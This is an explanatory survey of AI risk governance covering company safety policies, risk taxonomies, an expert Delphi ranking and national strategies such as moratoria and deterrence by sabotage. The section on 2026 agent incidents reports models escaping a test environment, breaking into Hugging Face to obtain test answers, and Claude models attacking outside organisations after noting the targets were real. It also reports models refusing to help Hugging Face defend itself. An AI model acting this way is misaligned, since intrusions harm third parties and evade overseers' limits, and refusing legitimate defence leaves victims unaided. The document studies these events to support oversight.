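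Anthropic itself moved sooner, launching Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, its announcement, describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Users could have the stronger model for ordinary work, while an attacker whose request triggered the safeguards would get only the weaker one. The company now relied on recognising dangerous requests instead of choosing its users, as it had done in April. This change is reasonable if the safeguards work, because a general release benefits far more people, but any dangerous request they miss reaches the kind of model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release two months earlier.

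The policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed for weapons, misalignment and automated research. For its regular risk reports, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already impose. In this instance, an export-control order forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June to 1 July.

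### Companies as judges of their own models

The most common criticism of these policies is that each company writes the threshold, runs the test and decides whether it has passed. The Michael Dukakis Institute made this point about Astra, noting that "Critical" was a level on OpenAI's own scale and that nobody outside could tell how it corresponded to another developer's. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that the framework sets no required level of assurance, so "sufficient" safeguards can mean whatever the company's leaders accept. Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it launched Fable 5. Anthropic said it did this to track the threat better, which may be correct, but outsiders had no say in the change.

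The companies' best reply is that nobody else knows the models well enough, and that rules fixed in advance become outdated. Anthropic's experience supports the second claim. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, it found that it had run some evaluations three days late and others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It also could not show that its models were six times below a threshold in scale, as the original policy required, because no method existed for predicting this. Companies have also published unfavourable findings about their own models, such as Astra's reduced monitorability, and the Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with unusually full disclosure. Such candour does not remove the conflict of interest when a costly delay depends on a close judgement. Anthropic seems to agree, as it thinks third parties should ultimately decide which safety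 arguments are adequate.

Outside scrutiny has begun to increase. In November 2026 OpenAI gave four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to internal models, training data and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but argued that it fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. These terms let outsiders check the company's evidence, but not set a threshold or stop a release.

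A common measure of capability would at least make thresholds comparable. On 30 November OpenAI proposed one based partly on *perplexity*, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a passage has *N* words or word fragments, and the model gave the one that actually came next a probability *p*ᵢ at each step, then:

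perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score is better. Under a system of perplexity limits, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each agreed limit. Perplexity is useful for this because it is continuous and hard to saturate. However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are difficult to compare and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Two models with equal perplexity could also differ greatly in their ability to hack, because later training can develop one skill far more than others. Regulators could use an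 agreed perplexity limit to decide when to examine a model, but they would still need separate tests for each threat.

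## Catalogues of threats and expert rankings of them, 2023 to 2026

Companies that test for each threat separately need a list of threats, but their own frameworks cover only a few. Starting in 2023, researchers compiled much fuller catalogues, which sorted threats by different principles and seldom compared one threat with another. In late 2025, a panel of 272 experts rated 24 threats on a common scale.

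### Sorting by source, intention and accountability

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divided catastrophic AI risks by their source into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Malicious use means misuse, and rogue AIs are systems that people fail to control. Organisational risks are accidents caused by complicated systems and a weak safety culture. This category was a useful addition because a laboratory with well-meaning staff and a model that works as intended can still lose a dangerous file if nobody checks who has access to it.

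In 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers classified risks by who, if anyone, intends the harm. In *misuse*, the user intends it. In *misalignment*, the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's wishes, while in a *mistake* it causes harm without knowing it. The fourth category is *structural risk*. An older scheme had three categories, misuse, accident and structure; the new one splits accidents into misalignment and mistakes, which need different specialists. Telling these two apart is difficult because it requires establishing what the system "knew", often from its written reasoning alone. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviewed these and many other catalogues and found the choice of categories fairly subjective.

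Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell sorted by accountability. Their paper, *TASRA* (2023), asks whose actions lead to a risk, whether those actors are unified and whether they act deliberately. The answers form a decision tree with six end points:

1. *Diffusion of responsibility*: no single institution is mainly responsible for the technology.
2. *Bigger than expected*: the technology has a far larger effect than its creators planned.
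3. *Worse than expected*: the creators planned a large effect and wrongly thought it would be good.
4. *Wilful indifference*: the creators carry on although they know of the harm.
5. *Criminal weaponisation*: criminals use the technology to do harm.
6. *State weaponisation*: states do so.

An example of the first type is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market. Critch and Russell also imagine a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with one another. Firms that keep human managers lose business, so machines gradually take control. By the time people notice that the web is using up farmland and drinking water, they depend on it too heavily to switch it off. Testing one model at a time could easily fail to reveal this danger. Critch and Russell attribute the same gap in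 Yampolskiy's matrix to the assumption that a system's creators share one intention.

The tree covers every case because the first type includes any risk for which no institution is responsible. Critch and Russell concede that completeness alone is worth little, since sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case. Their method has the advantage of helping to identify someone who can be held to account. Its weakness is that the difference between an unexpected harm and wilful indifference depends on what a company knew, which outsiders may learn only after a long inquiry.

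### The AI Risk Repository

By 2024 there were so many catalogues that Peter Slattery and colleagues began to collect them in *The AI risk repository*, which they expanded in March 2026. The repository is partly an attempt to clarify the vocabulary. "Privacy", for instance, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to people's freedom from government surveillance.

Slattery and colleagues found 17,288 documents by searching databases and citations and consulting experts. They used software that learns from reviewers' choices to decide which to screen first. They stopped after screening 7,945, when they were unlikely to find more relevant ones, then read 91 in full and kept 43. They later added 31 that experts suggested. The team extracted 1,725 risks from the resulting 74 frameworks, keeping the original wording where possible. It then tried to classify the risks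 using existing taxonomies and changed the categories until they fitted.

The work produced two taxonomies. The *causal taxonomy* records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment, with a further option each time for mixed or unclear cases. The *domain taxonomy* sorts by the kind of hazard or harm, in seven domains and 24 subdomains:

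| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud |
| Human-computer interaction | Over-reliance; loss of human agency |
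| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Centralised power; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety | Goals in conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; unreliability; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

The frameworks attributed 42 per cent of the coded risks to AI systems and 38 per cent to human decisions. They placed 62 per cent after deployment and only 13 per cent before it. These shares measure how often the frameworks list each kind of risk, so they are no guide to danger. If ten frameworks list biased hiring software and one lists an engineered pandemic, biased hiring counts ten times as much. The low figure for harm before deployment looks like an oversight, given what happened during companies' tests in 2026.

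On average a framework covered eight of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 20. Only 7 per cent dealt with risks from many interacting AI systems. Because the repository covers all 24 subdomains, it is a good checklist for anyone writing a safety plan, and a systematic version of the search for "orphaned" risks that Turchin and Denkenberger had wanted. It is less reliable for measurement, because the team did not have two people code every entry separately, and nobody has tested whether independent users would put the same new risk in the same category. It also does not record how likely or severe a risk is.

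### Degrees of loss of control

A single entry in such a catalogue, such as loss of control, can cover anything from an assistant ignoring an instruction to the end of humanity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, therefore tried to divide loss of control by degree. They found that even the most widely agreed definitions conflict. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report counts only cases with no clear path to regaining control. One coding agent wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing, which arguably meets the European definition but not the report's.

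Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four leading definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They wanted to place each scenario by its *severity*, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by its *persistence*, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They used cost as a proxy for both and converted it to a logarithmic score:

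score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $550 trillion, which stands for human extinction, scores 100. The three degrees are:

- *Deviation*: some harm or inconvenience that is fairly easy to contain, costing less than about $1.4 billion (a score of 62).
- *Bounded loss of control*: great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control*: the greatest possible harm, with no way back, such as extinction.

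The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell in the bounded category and four in the strict one, and the least costly scenario came to about $30 billion. Stix and colleagues therefore concluded that writers do not normally mean deviations when they discuss loss of control.

Because each scenario has the same dollar figure on both axes, all 12 lie on one diagonal line and the second axis adds no information. The scale has no place for a rogue program that nobody can delete but that does little damage, although such a program is plainly out of control. The middle category is also very broad, with an upper limit nearly 400,000 times its lower one. The degrees are still useful for distinguishing a deleted database from an extinction scenario. Stix and colleagues warn against ignoring deviations, because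 some may be early signs of something worse and people may not notice when they lose control.

Their practical advice does not depend on the boundaries. Because researchers disagree about which abilities would let a system escape control, the advice is to limit things people can already adjust, namely the setting a system works in, the resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do with them.

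### Dimensions and pathways

Chin described each risk by several attributes at once instead of assigning it to a single category. There are seven dimensions, each chosen because it suggests some remedies over others:

| Dimension | Possible values | Example of a matching remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional | Identity checks on customers, against intentional harm |
| Competency | The system succeeds at something harmful, or fails at its task | Tests of dangerous abilities, for the first |
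| Entity | Humans, AI, or both | Better records of what AI agents do |
| Polarity | One agent or many | A map of how the agents interact |
| Linearity | A direct chain of events, or feedback and cascades | Safety analysis of the whole system, for cascades |
| Reach | People involved in the activity, or outsiders too | Impact assessments, for outsiders |
| Order | Direct effects or knock-on effects | Evaluation in real use, for knock-on effects |

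The values allow 192 combinations (3 × 2⁶). Chin applied the scheme to six broad risks, marking a dimension "variable" where it does not matter. A causal pathway then sets out the sequence of events. For a biological weapon, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Planners can use the dimensions to identify measures that suit a whole class of risks, and the pathway to find the step at which to intervene.

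Classifying threats on more dimensions also creates more room for disagreement. Chin classes the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as "internalised", which the paper defines as harm mostly confined to those involved in the activity. Nearly all the victims of a pathogen are outsiders, so the definition implies the opposite classification. A planner who relied on Chin's classification would skip the remedies meant for outsiders.

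### The Delphi study

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the repository's 24 subdomains. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

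Each expert judged severity only in fields they knew, so the number rating a risk ranged from 34 to 163. They distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
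| 2: Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Interference in elections |
| 3: Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic suppression of voters |
| 4: Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5: Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian lock-in |

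The experts considered two futures. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, while under "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts. With business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
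|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Centralised power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

Five risks stayed above 10 per cent even with mitigations. Three are in the table, and the others are environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). No risk fell below 5 per cent. The estimate for AI systems with goals that conflict with human goals fell by eight percentage points to 9 per cent. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more, which may mean that experts think races are easier to control, or only that a high estimate has more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish between these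 explanations.

The panel also rated AI users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but gave them at most moderate responsibility for addressing the risks. It assigned the most responsibility to governance bodies, such as regulators, and to developers of general-purpose models. It rated the information, finance and national security sectors as the most vulnerable. The experts agreed far more on ratings at the ends of these scales than on those in the middle.

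### How far to trust the ranking

The order of the leading risks is uncertain. The interval for centralised power contains the central estimates for both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so a somewhat different group of experts could have ranked these risks in a different order. The intervals show only how much the average might vary with the choice of experts. They don't measure how well experts in general forecast. When all the participants picked their three greatest worries from the full list, only 26.8 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

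Several categories also overlap, so their figures can't be combined as if the risks were independent. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and a race between developers makes either more likely. Eighteen independent risks of 10 per cent each would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But if every catastrophe on the list arose through dangerous capabilities, the chance would be only that category's 21.5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined estimate and warn readers against inferring a high one.

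The anchors for different kinds of harm are also unequal. If a life is valued at $10 million, for example, a million deaths amount to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the $100 billion financial threshold for the same level. Saeri and colleagues suggest that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Two risks with equal chances of "catastrophe" could therefore involve very different amounts of harm. The financial scale also has a gap. A pilot test led the team to raise the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion, but they did not extend the level below, so a loss of $50 billion now falls into no level.

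The choice of participants probably pushed the estimates up. Some experts nominated themselves, and people who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer. Of the 826 experts the team invited directly or through colleagues, only 163 completed the survey. Of the participants who stated their region, 79 per cent came from North America or Europe. Each risk was assessed by specialists in it, who may take it more seriously than others would. Environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent, had the smallest group, with 34 experts. Earlier research on long-range forecasting found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. Forecasting tournaments had produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but some of those were for far larger catastrophes, with 800 million deaths instead of one million,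 so bias does not explain the whole gap.

The mitigations were deliberately vague, so each expert may have imagined a different set of measures. The study is good evidence that specialists see serious danger in many areas, but poor evidence for any particular percentage. It did not cover which measures work or what they cost, so it cannot show where additional money should be spent.

### The agent incidents of 2026 under four schemes

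In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with their usual refusals reduced. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models broke out of an isolated test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

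Anthropic then searched its own records and found six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three outside organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models did not have to break out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test machines connected to the internet. The models' instructions described everything as a simulation without a connection. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts later raised the count from three incidents to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The fourth dated from January, but nobody found it until August.

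In a separate case, *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026) reports that both companies' models behaved deceptively and harmfully during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so the model had no confinement to escape.

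Four of the schemes classify the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as follows:

| Sorting principle | OpenAI's incident | Anthropic's incidents | Who is expected to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who means the harm | Misalignment | Mistake, with signs of misalignment | Researchers who train the models; engineers who build the tests |
| Who is accountable | Bigger than expected | Bigger than expected, or diffusion of responsibility | The developer; regulators and courts where several firms share the fault |
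| Entity, intent and timing | AI system, intentional, during testing | Humans and AI together, unintentional, during testing | Bodies that set technical standards and rules for staff |
| Degree of lost control | Deviation | Deviation | Whoever grants the system access and permissions |

Under DeepMind's principle, the two companies have different problems. OpenAI's models pursued a narrow goal by means the company did not want, and it concluded that it needed stronger alignment as well as better containment and monitoring. Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure, while admitting that the line is not sharp. Its label fits most of the evidence, but not all. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on. Anthropic explains that the model assumed the real company was part of the exercise, but reports that reasoning in only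 two of the runs. Mythos 5 noted that its action would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Only the newest model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the milder label, but it also published the evidence against that label.

Sorting by accountability shifts attention from the models to the firms. Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked the connection, and neither did. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which settles who repairs the tests but not who compensates the victims. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson quote Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who thought an ordinary security company could face lawsuits and regulatory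 action for similar mistakes. A developer that repeated such a test without fixing the containment would know the danger, so its case would be classified closer to wilful indifference.

In the repository's causal taxonomy, "intentional" means that the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, so OpenAI's incident counts as intentional even though no person wanted it. Timing is harder to code. Some of the models were already on sale, but the tested versions lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have. A legal duty can depend on whether an incident happened during testing. When two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, they named the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger. But the bill's reporting duty covers only events outside structured testing, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, so a developer would not have to report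 a repeat of the incident that the sponsors cited. The bill's draft is dated 13 July, before the intrusion became public.

Judged by severity, both companies' incidents look like deviations, since nothing disclosed suggests losses near $1.4 billion. National emergency planners could therefore leave them to the people who decide what test machines are allowed to access. That approach would be too lax if the known cases are a small sample of those that have occurred. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official whom Gallagher and colleagues interviewed, observed that Anthropic found its cases because it started looking, and that nobody knows how common such hacking is.

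A remedy for one category of risk can also hinder the response to another. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first asked Anthropic's models to help with its defence. The models refused because their safeguards against misuse treated analysing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead.

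## National strategies compared: cooperation, advantage and deterrence, 2024 to 2026

How fast the world builds more capable AI depends largely on governments, above all those of the United States and China, rather than on any single company. Since 2024, several groups of analysts have compared the strategies open to these governments. They consider which conditions suit each strategy and how it would affect relations between nuclear powers. The earlier list of four global solutions instead sorted strategies by how many advanced AIs would eventually exist.

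### Three strategies on a grid

In 2024 Martin, Bullock and Katzke compared three strategies for the arrival of AI that can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically important task:

- *Cooperative development*: governments regulate AI, and trustworthy developers use their lead to build protective systems and spread them widely. No single project dominates.
- *Strategic advantage*: the United States or a coalition of allies takes close control of its AI companies and races to build aligned AI first. It then uses its lead to stop hostile states, criminals and misaligned systems.
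- *Global moratorium*: states jointly slow or pause the most advanced development, mainly by controlling computing power, until it is safe to continue.

The choice depends mainly on two unknowns. One is the time left before such AI arrives. The other is how hard alignment is, on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, existing methods such as training on human approval are enough. Levels 4 to 7 need methods that are still experimental, such as reading a model's internal workings. Levels 8 to 10 need fundamentally new approaches, or alignment is impossible. In simplified form, the grid selects these strategies:

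| Time available | Easy alignment (1–3) | Moderate (4–7) | Very hard (8–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short (arrival by about 2027) | Possibly moratorium | Possibly moratorium | Moratorium |
| Short (under 5 years) | Advantage | Advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| Medium (5 to 20 years) | Cooperation | Cooperation with strong institutions, or advantage | Moratorium |
| Long (over 20 years) | Cooperation | Cooperation | Cooperation |

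If alignment is easy and time is short, the main dangers are misuse and war, and one well-run project with a clear lead might contain them. If time is very short, even well-aligned AI would arrive before society had prepared for its misuse. If alignment is very hard, winning the race doesn't help, because the winner can't control the system either. Cooperation works best when advanced AI is decades away, even if alignment is very hard, since researchers may find a new approach. Campaigning for a moratorium too early could use up political support before it is needed.

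The grid is based on the assumptions that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no prior preference among them. Martin and colleagues thought cooperation would be the easiest to enact and a moratorium the hardest. A government that already considers an arms race exceptionally dangerous should therefore look for stronger evidence than the grid requires before choosing strategic advantage.

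Finding the right row is harder, because current forecasts of AGI fall in both the top and bottom halves of the table. Nobody has measured how hard it would be to align a superintelligence either, so a government has to choose a strategy without knowing which cell applies.

### Which changes of course stay open

A government in this position should consider how easily it can change strategy later. Cooperation keeps the most options open, because states that already inspect and license AI projects can gradually tighten their rules into a moratorium, or can turn to a national race if cooperation breaks down.

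Leaving a race is much harder, because rivals will have started their own programmes and will have less reason to believe an offer to slow down. A moratorium can give way to cooperation, as some of its advocates plan, but it may leave a hardware overhang. Martin and colleagues considered it infeasible to switch from a moratorium to strategic advantage.

They therefore treated cooperation as the default under uncertainty. This is sensible as long as governments recognise the need to switch while they still can. Regulators who wait for proof that alignment is very hard may get it with only a few months left, too late to negotiate a moratorium. Cooperation within one country can also turn into a national race without anyone deciding on it, particularly if all the leading companies are there and the government gradually takes control of them.

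### When a small chance of disaster favours delay

A reader of the comparison objected that cooperation and advantage are the best strategies in their cells only if alignment is known to be easy. The reader argued that even a modest chance that alignment is hard should favour delay, because a catastrophe would be much worse than waiting.

Suppose that the probability of catastrophe without a delay is 0.1, that the catastrophe would bring a loss of 100, and that delay costs 5 in lost benefits. Then:

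expected loss from going ahead = 0.1 × 100 = 10

loss from delay = 5

Delay is better, and would remain better at any probability above 0.05. One of the comparison's authors partly agreed, and expected a calculation over all possible conditions to favour a moratorium more often than the grid does.

The calculation is simplified in several ways. First, it assumes that waiting removes the danger altogether. If researchers cut the probability only from 0.1 to 0.06 during the delay, the total loss would be 5 + 6 = 11, compared with 10 for going ahead. With these figures, a delay must at least halve the probability to make up for the loss it causes.

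An attempted moratorium may also fail. The same author replied that the worst result could be a half-successful moratorium, which slows careful developers while reckless ones overtake them. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *q*, success carries a loss of 5, and failure raises the chance of catastrophe to 0.15. The expected loss is 5*q* + 15(1 − *q*), so trying is better than going ahead only if *q* is above one half.

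Other omissions favour delay. The figure of 0.1 covers misaligned AI but not misuse or war, which more time might also make less likely. If the loss is human extinction, 100 may be far too small. With a loss of 1,000, delay would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.005. People who value future generations differently can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about delay. The sum also leaves out a third option, such as cooperation that halves the danger but brings a loss of 1. Its total would be 6, close enough to the 5 for delay that small changes in the assumptions would reverse the order.

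### Four scenarios and their ratings

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four paths that the world might take. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and used the scenarios to organise about 400 research questions. In *Off Switch and Halt*, states build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere and eventually use them. In *US National Project*, the American government races for unilateral control of advanced AI. *Light-Touch* continues private development under limited regulation, and in *Threat of Sabotage* countries hold back because rivals might wreck their projects. Barnett and Scher rated each for four kinds of catastrophe:

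| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" means that harmful values or institutions become permanent, as under a stable worldwide dictatorship.

The ratings are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, who openly favour a halt. They rate a halt at least as safe as every alternative on all four risks, so no weighting of the risks could make another scenario safer. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on the ratings. They list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a halt, but their table has no column for the chance that it fails. A low rating for war may well be right for a halt that every major power accepts, but not for one that a coalition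 had to impose on an unwilling nuclear power.

The ratings are more informative about the other three scenarios, which involve trade-offs. A national project can keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but it increases the danger of war and of an authoritarian seizure of power. Moving from Light-Touch to Threat of Sabotage would reduce the risks of loss of control and misuse but increase the risk of war. Barnett and Scher doubt that Light-Touch can last, because governments will want more control over AI as its military and economic importance grows.

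### Safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem, offers a way to plan without first choosing a cell or a scenario. Carlsmith separates the technical difficulty of the problem, which people cannot change, from civilisation's competence in responding to it. The overall chance of avoiding failure is a sum over the possible difficulties:

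P(success) = Σ P(difficulty *i*) × P(success, given difficulty *i*)

Suppose alignment has a 0.5 probability of being easy, 0.3 of being moderately hard and 0.2 of being very hard, and the chances of success are 0.95, 0.7 and 0.1 respectively. The overall chance of success is then 0.475 + 0.21 + 0.02, or about 0.71. Raising the chance of success in the moderate case by 0.2 adds 0.06 to the total, while the same improvement in the very hard case adds 0.04. A planner should compare these gains and the resources each would require, instead of preparing only for the most likely case or only for the worst.

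Carlsmith pictures each developer as having a *capability frontier*, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, and a *safety range*, the most powerful AI it could build and deploy safely. The aim is to keep the first inside the second. Three factors determine whether this happens:

- *Safety progress* extends the safety range, for example through better control of an AI's motives.
- *Risk evaluation* measures where the frontier and the edge of the range are, and forecasts where the next step will lead.
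- *Capability restraint* holds development back when the next step would be unsafe.

OpenAI needed all three factors when it tested Astra, paused some of its training and strengthened its safeguards. A weakness in one factor can undo the others. Without good evaluation, a developer exercising restraint may stop harmless work and continue dangerous work, and an accurate warning is useless if the developer will not stop. The least careful developer can also put everyone else at risk, so Carlsmith includes laws, shared research and verified agreements, which affect what all developers do.

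On this view, the rival strategies are partly different ways to obtain restraint. Careful companies may restrain themselves, treaties may require it, and rivals may enforce it with threats. Carlsmith calls a global pause and a regime of mutual sabotage "waystations", meaning intermediate goals. Anyone who proposes one still has to explain what people should do with the extra time.

### Defensive technology and social adaptation

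One use for extra time is to make the world harder to damage. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed *defensive acceleration*, which means investing heavily in technologies that favour the defender, such as secure software and protection against pandemics. Its supporters generally expect dangerous abilities to spread eventually, so they want the first responsible developer to gain each ability as long as possible before the first irresponsible one. In that time, the responsible developer's AI can find software flaws, design vaccines or check other AI systems.

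Anthropic's Project Glasswing was a small version of this, and gave selected defenders a head start of about five months before OpenAI released Astra. That can be enough time to repair software that a few large companies maintain, but it's much less useful for hospitals and factories that take years to replace their equipment.

Attackers often have this speed advantage. A single attacker can use a technology as soon as it works, whereas defenders usually have to protect a whole society, which requires budgets, laws and consent. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration for this reason, and cite biological weapons, which look much easier to make than to defend against. Their objection is strongest for engineered pathogens and weaker for software, where a company can find a flaw once and send the repair to millions of machines.

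Social adaptation means taking measures that technology alone cannot provide, such as training staff to work when AI systems fail and keeping essential services from depending on a single supplier. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, presents it as a source of national advantage. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", according to which complicated, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail whatever their operators do. A country's benefit from AI is its gains minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that is second to develop advanced AI may still do better over time. According to RAND, which published the paper, even a modest lead in resilience could be enough for it to do so, and resilience matters more as failures become more severe and spread more easily.

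This argument is politically useful because it gives governments a selfish reason to invest in safety. It covers harms from which a country can recover. Resilience might contain a rogue program or an economic shock, but it offers little protection against a superintelligence that has already gained a decisive advantage.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Barnett and Scher's fourth scenario resembles the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They propose deterrence among the great powers, nonproliferation towards everyone else, and competitiveness. They reject leaving developers alone, a voluntary moratorium that nobody can enforce, and a national race for a monopoly on superintelligence.

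Nonproliferation aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips as they track materials for nuclear weapons, companies would protect their models' weights from theft, and developers would build safeguards into the models. Hendrycks and colleagues stress nonproliferation because they expect attack to be easier than defence in fields such as biology. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and making more chips at home so that a war over Taiwan would not cut off the supply.

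They call the deterrence part *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals, perhaps even by neutralising their nuclear weapons.
2. The rivals could not trust a promise to use that power peacefully. If the state lost control of the system, they would be in danger as well.
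3. They have the means to watch and damage its AI projects.
4. They will therefore threaten to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and each state will hold back because it expects this.

MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence, because it threatens to destroy an AI project before it succeeds rather than to punish an attack afterwards. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) lists seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, such as clear attribution and weapons that survive a first strike. It finds four missing from MAIM and the other three doubtful. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that some of these features matter only for retaliation, since a sabotaged training run has failed whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. This is right about the sabotage itself, but attribution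 still matters afterwards, because the victim may strike back at the wrong country.

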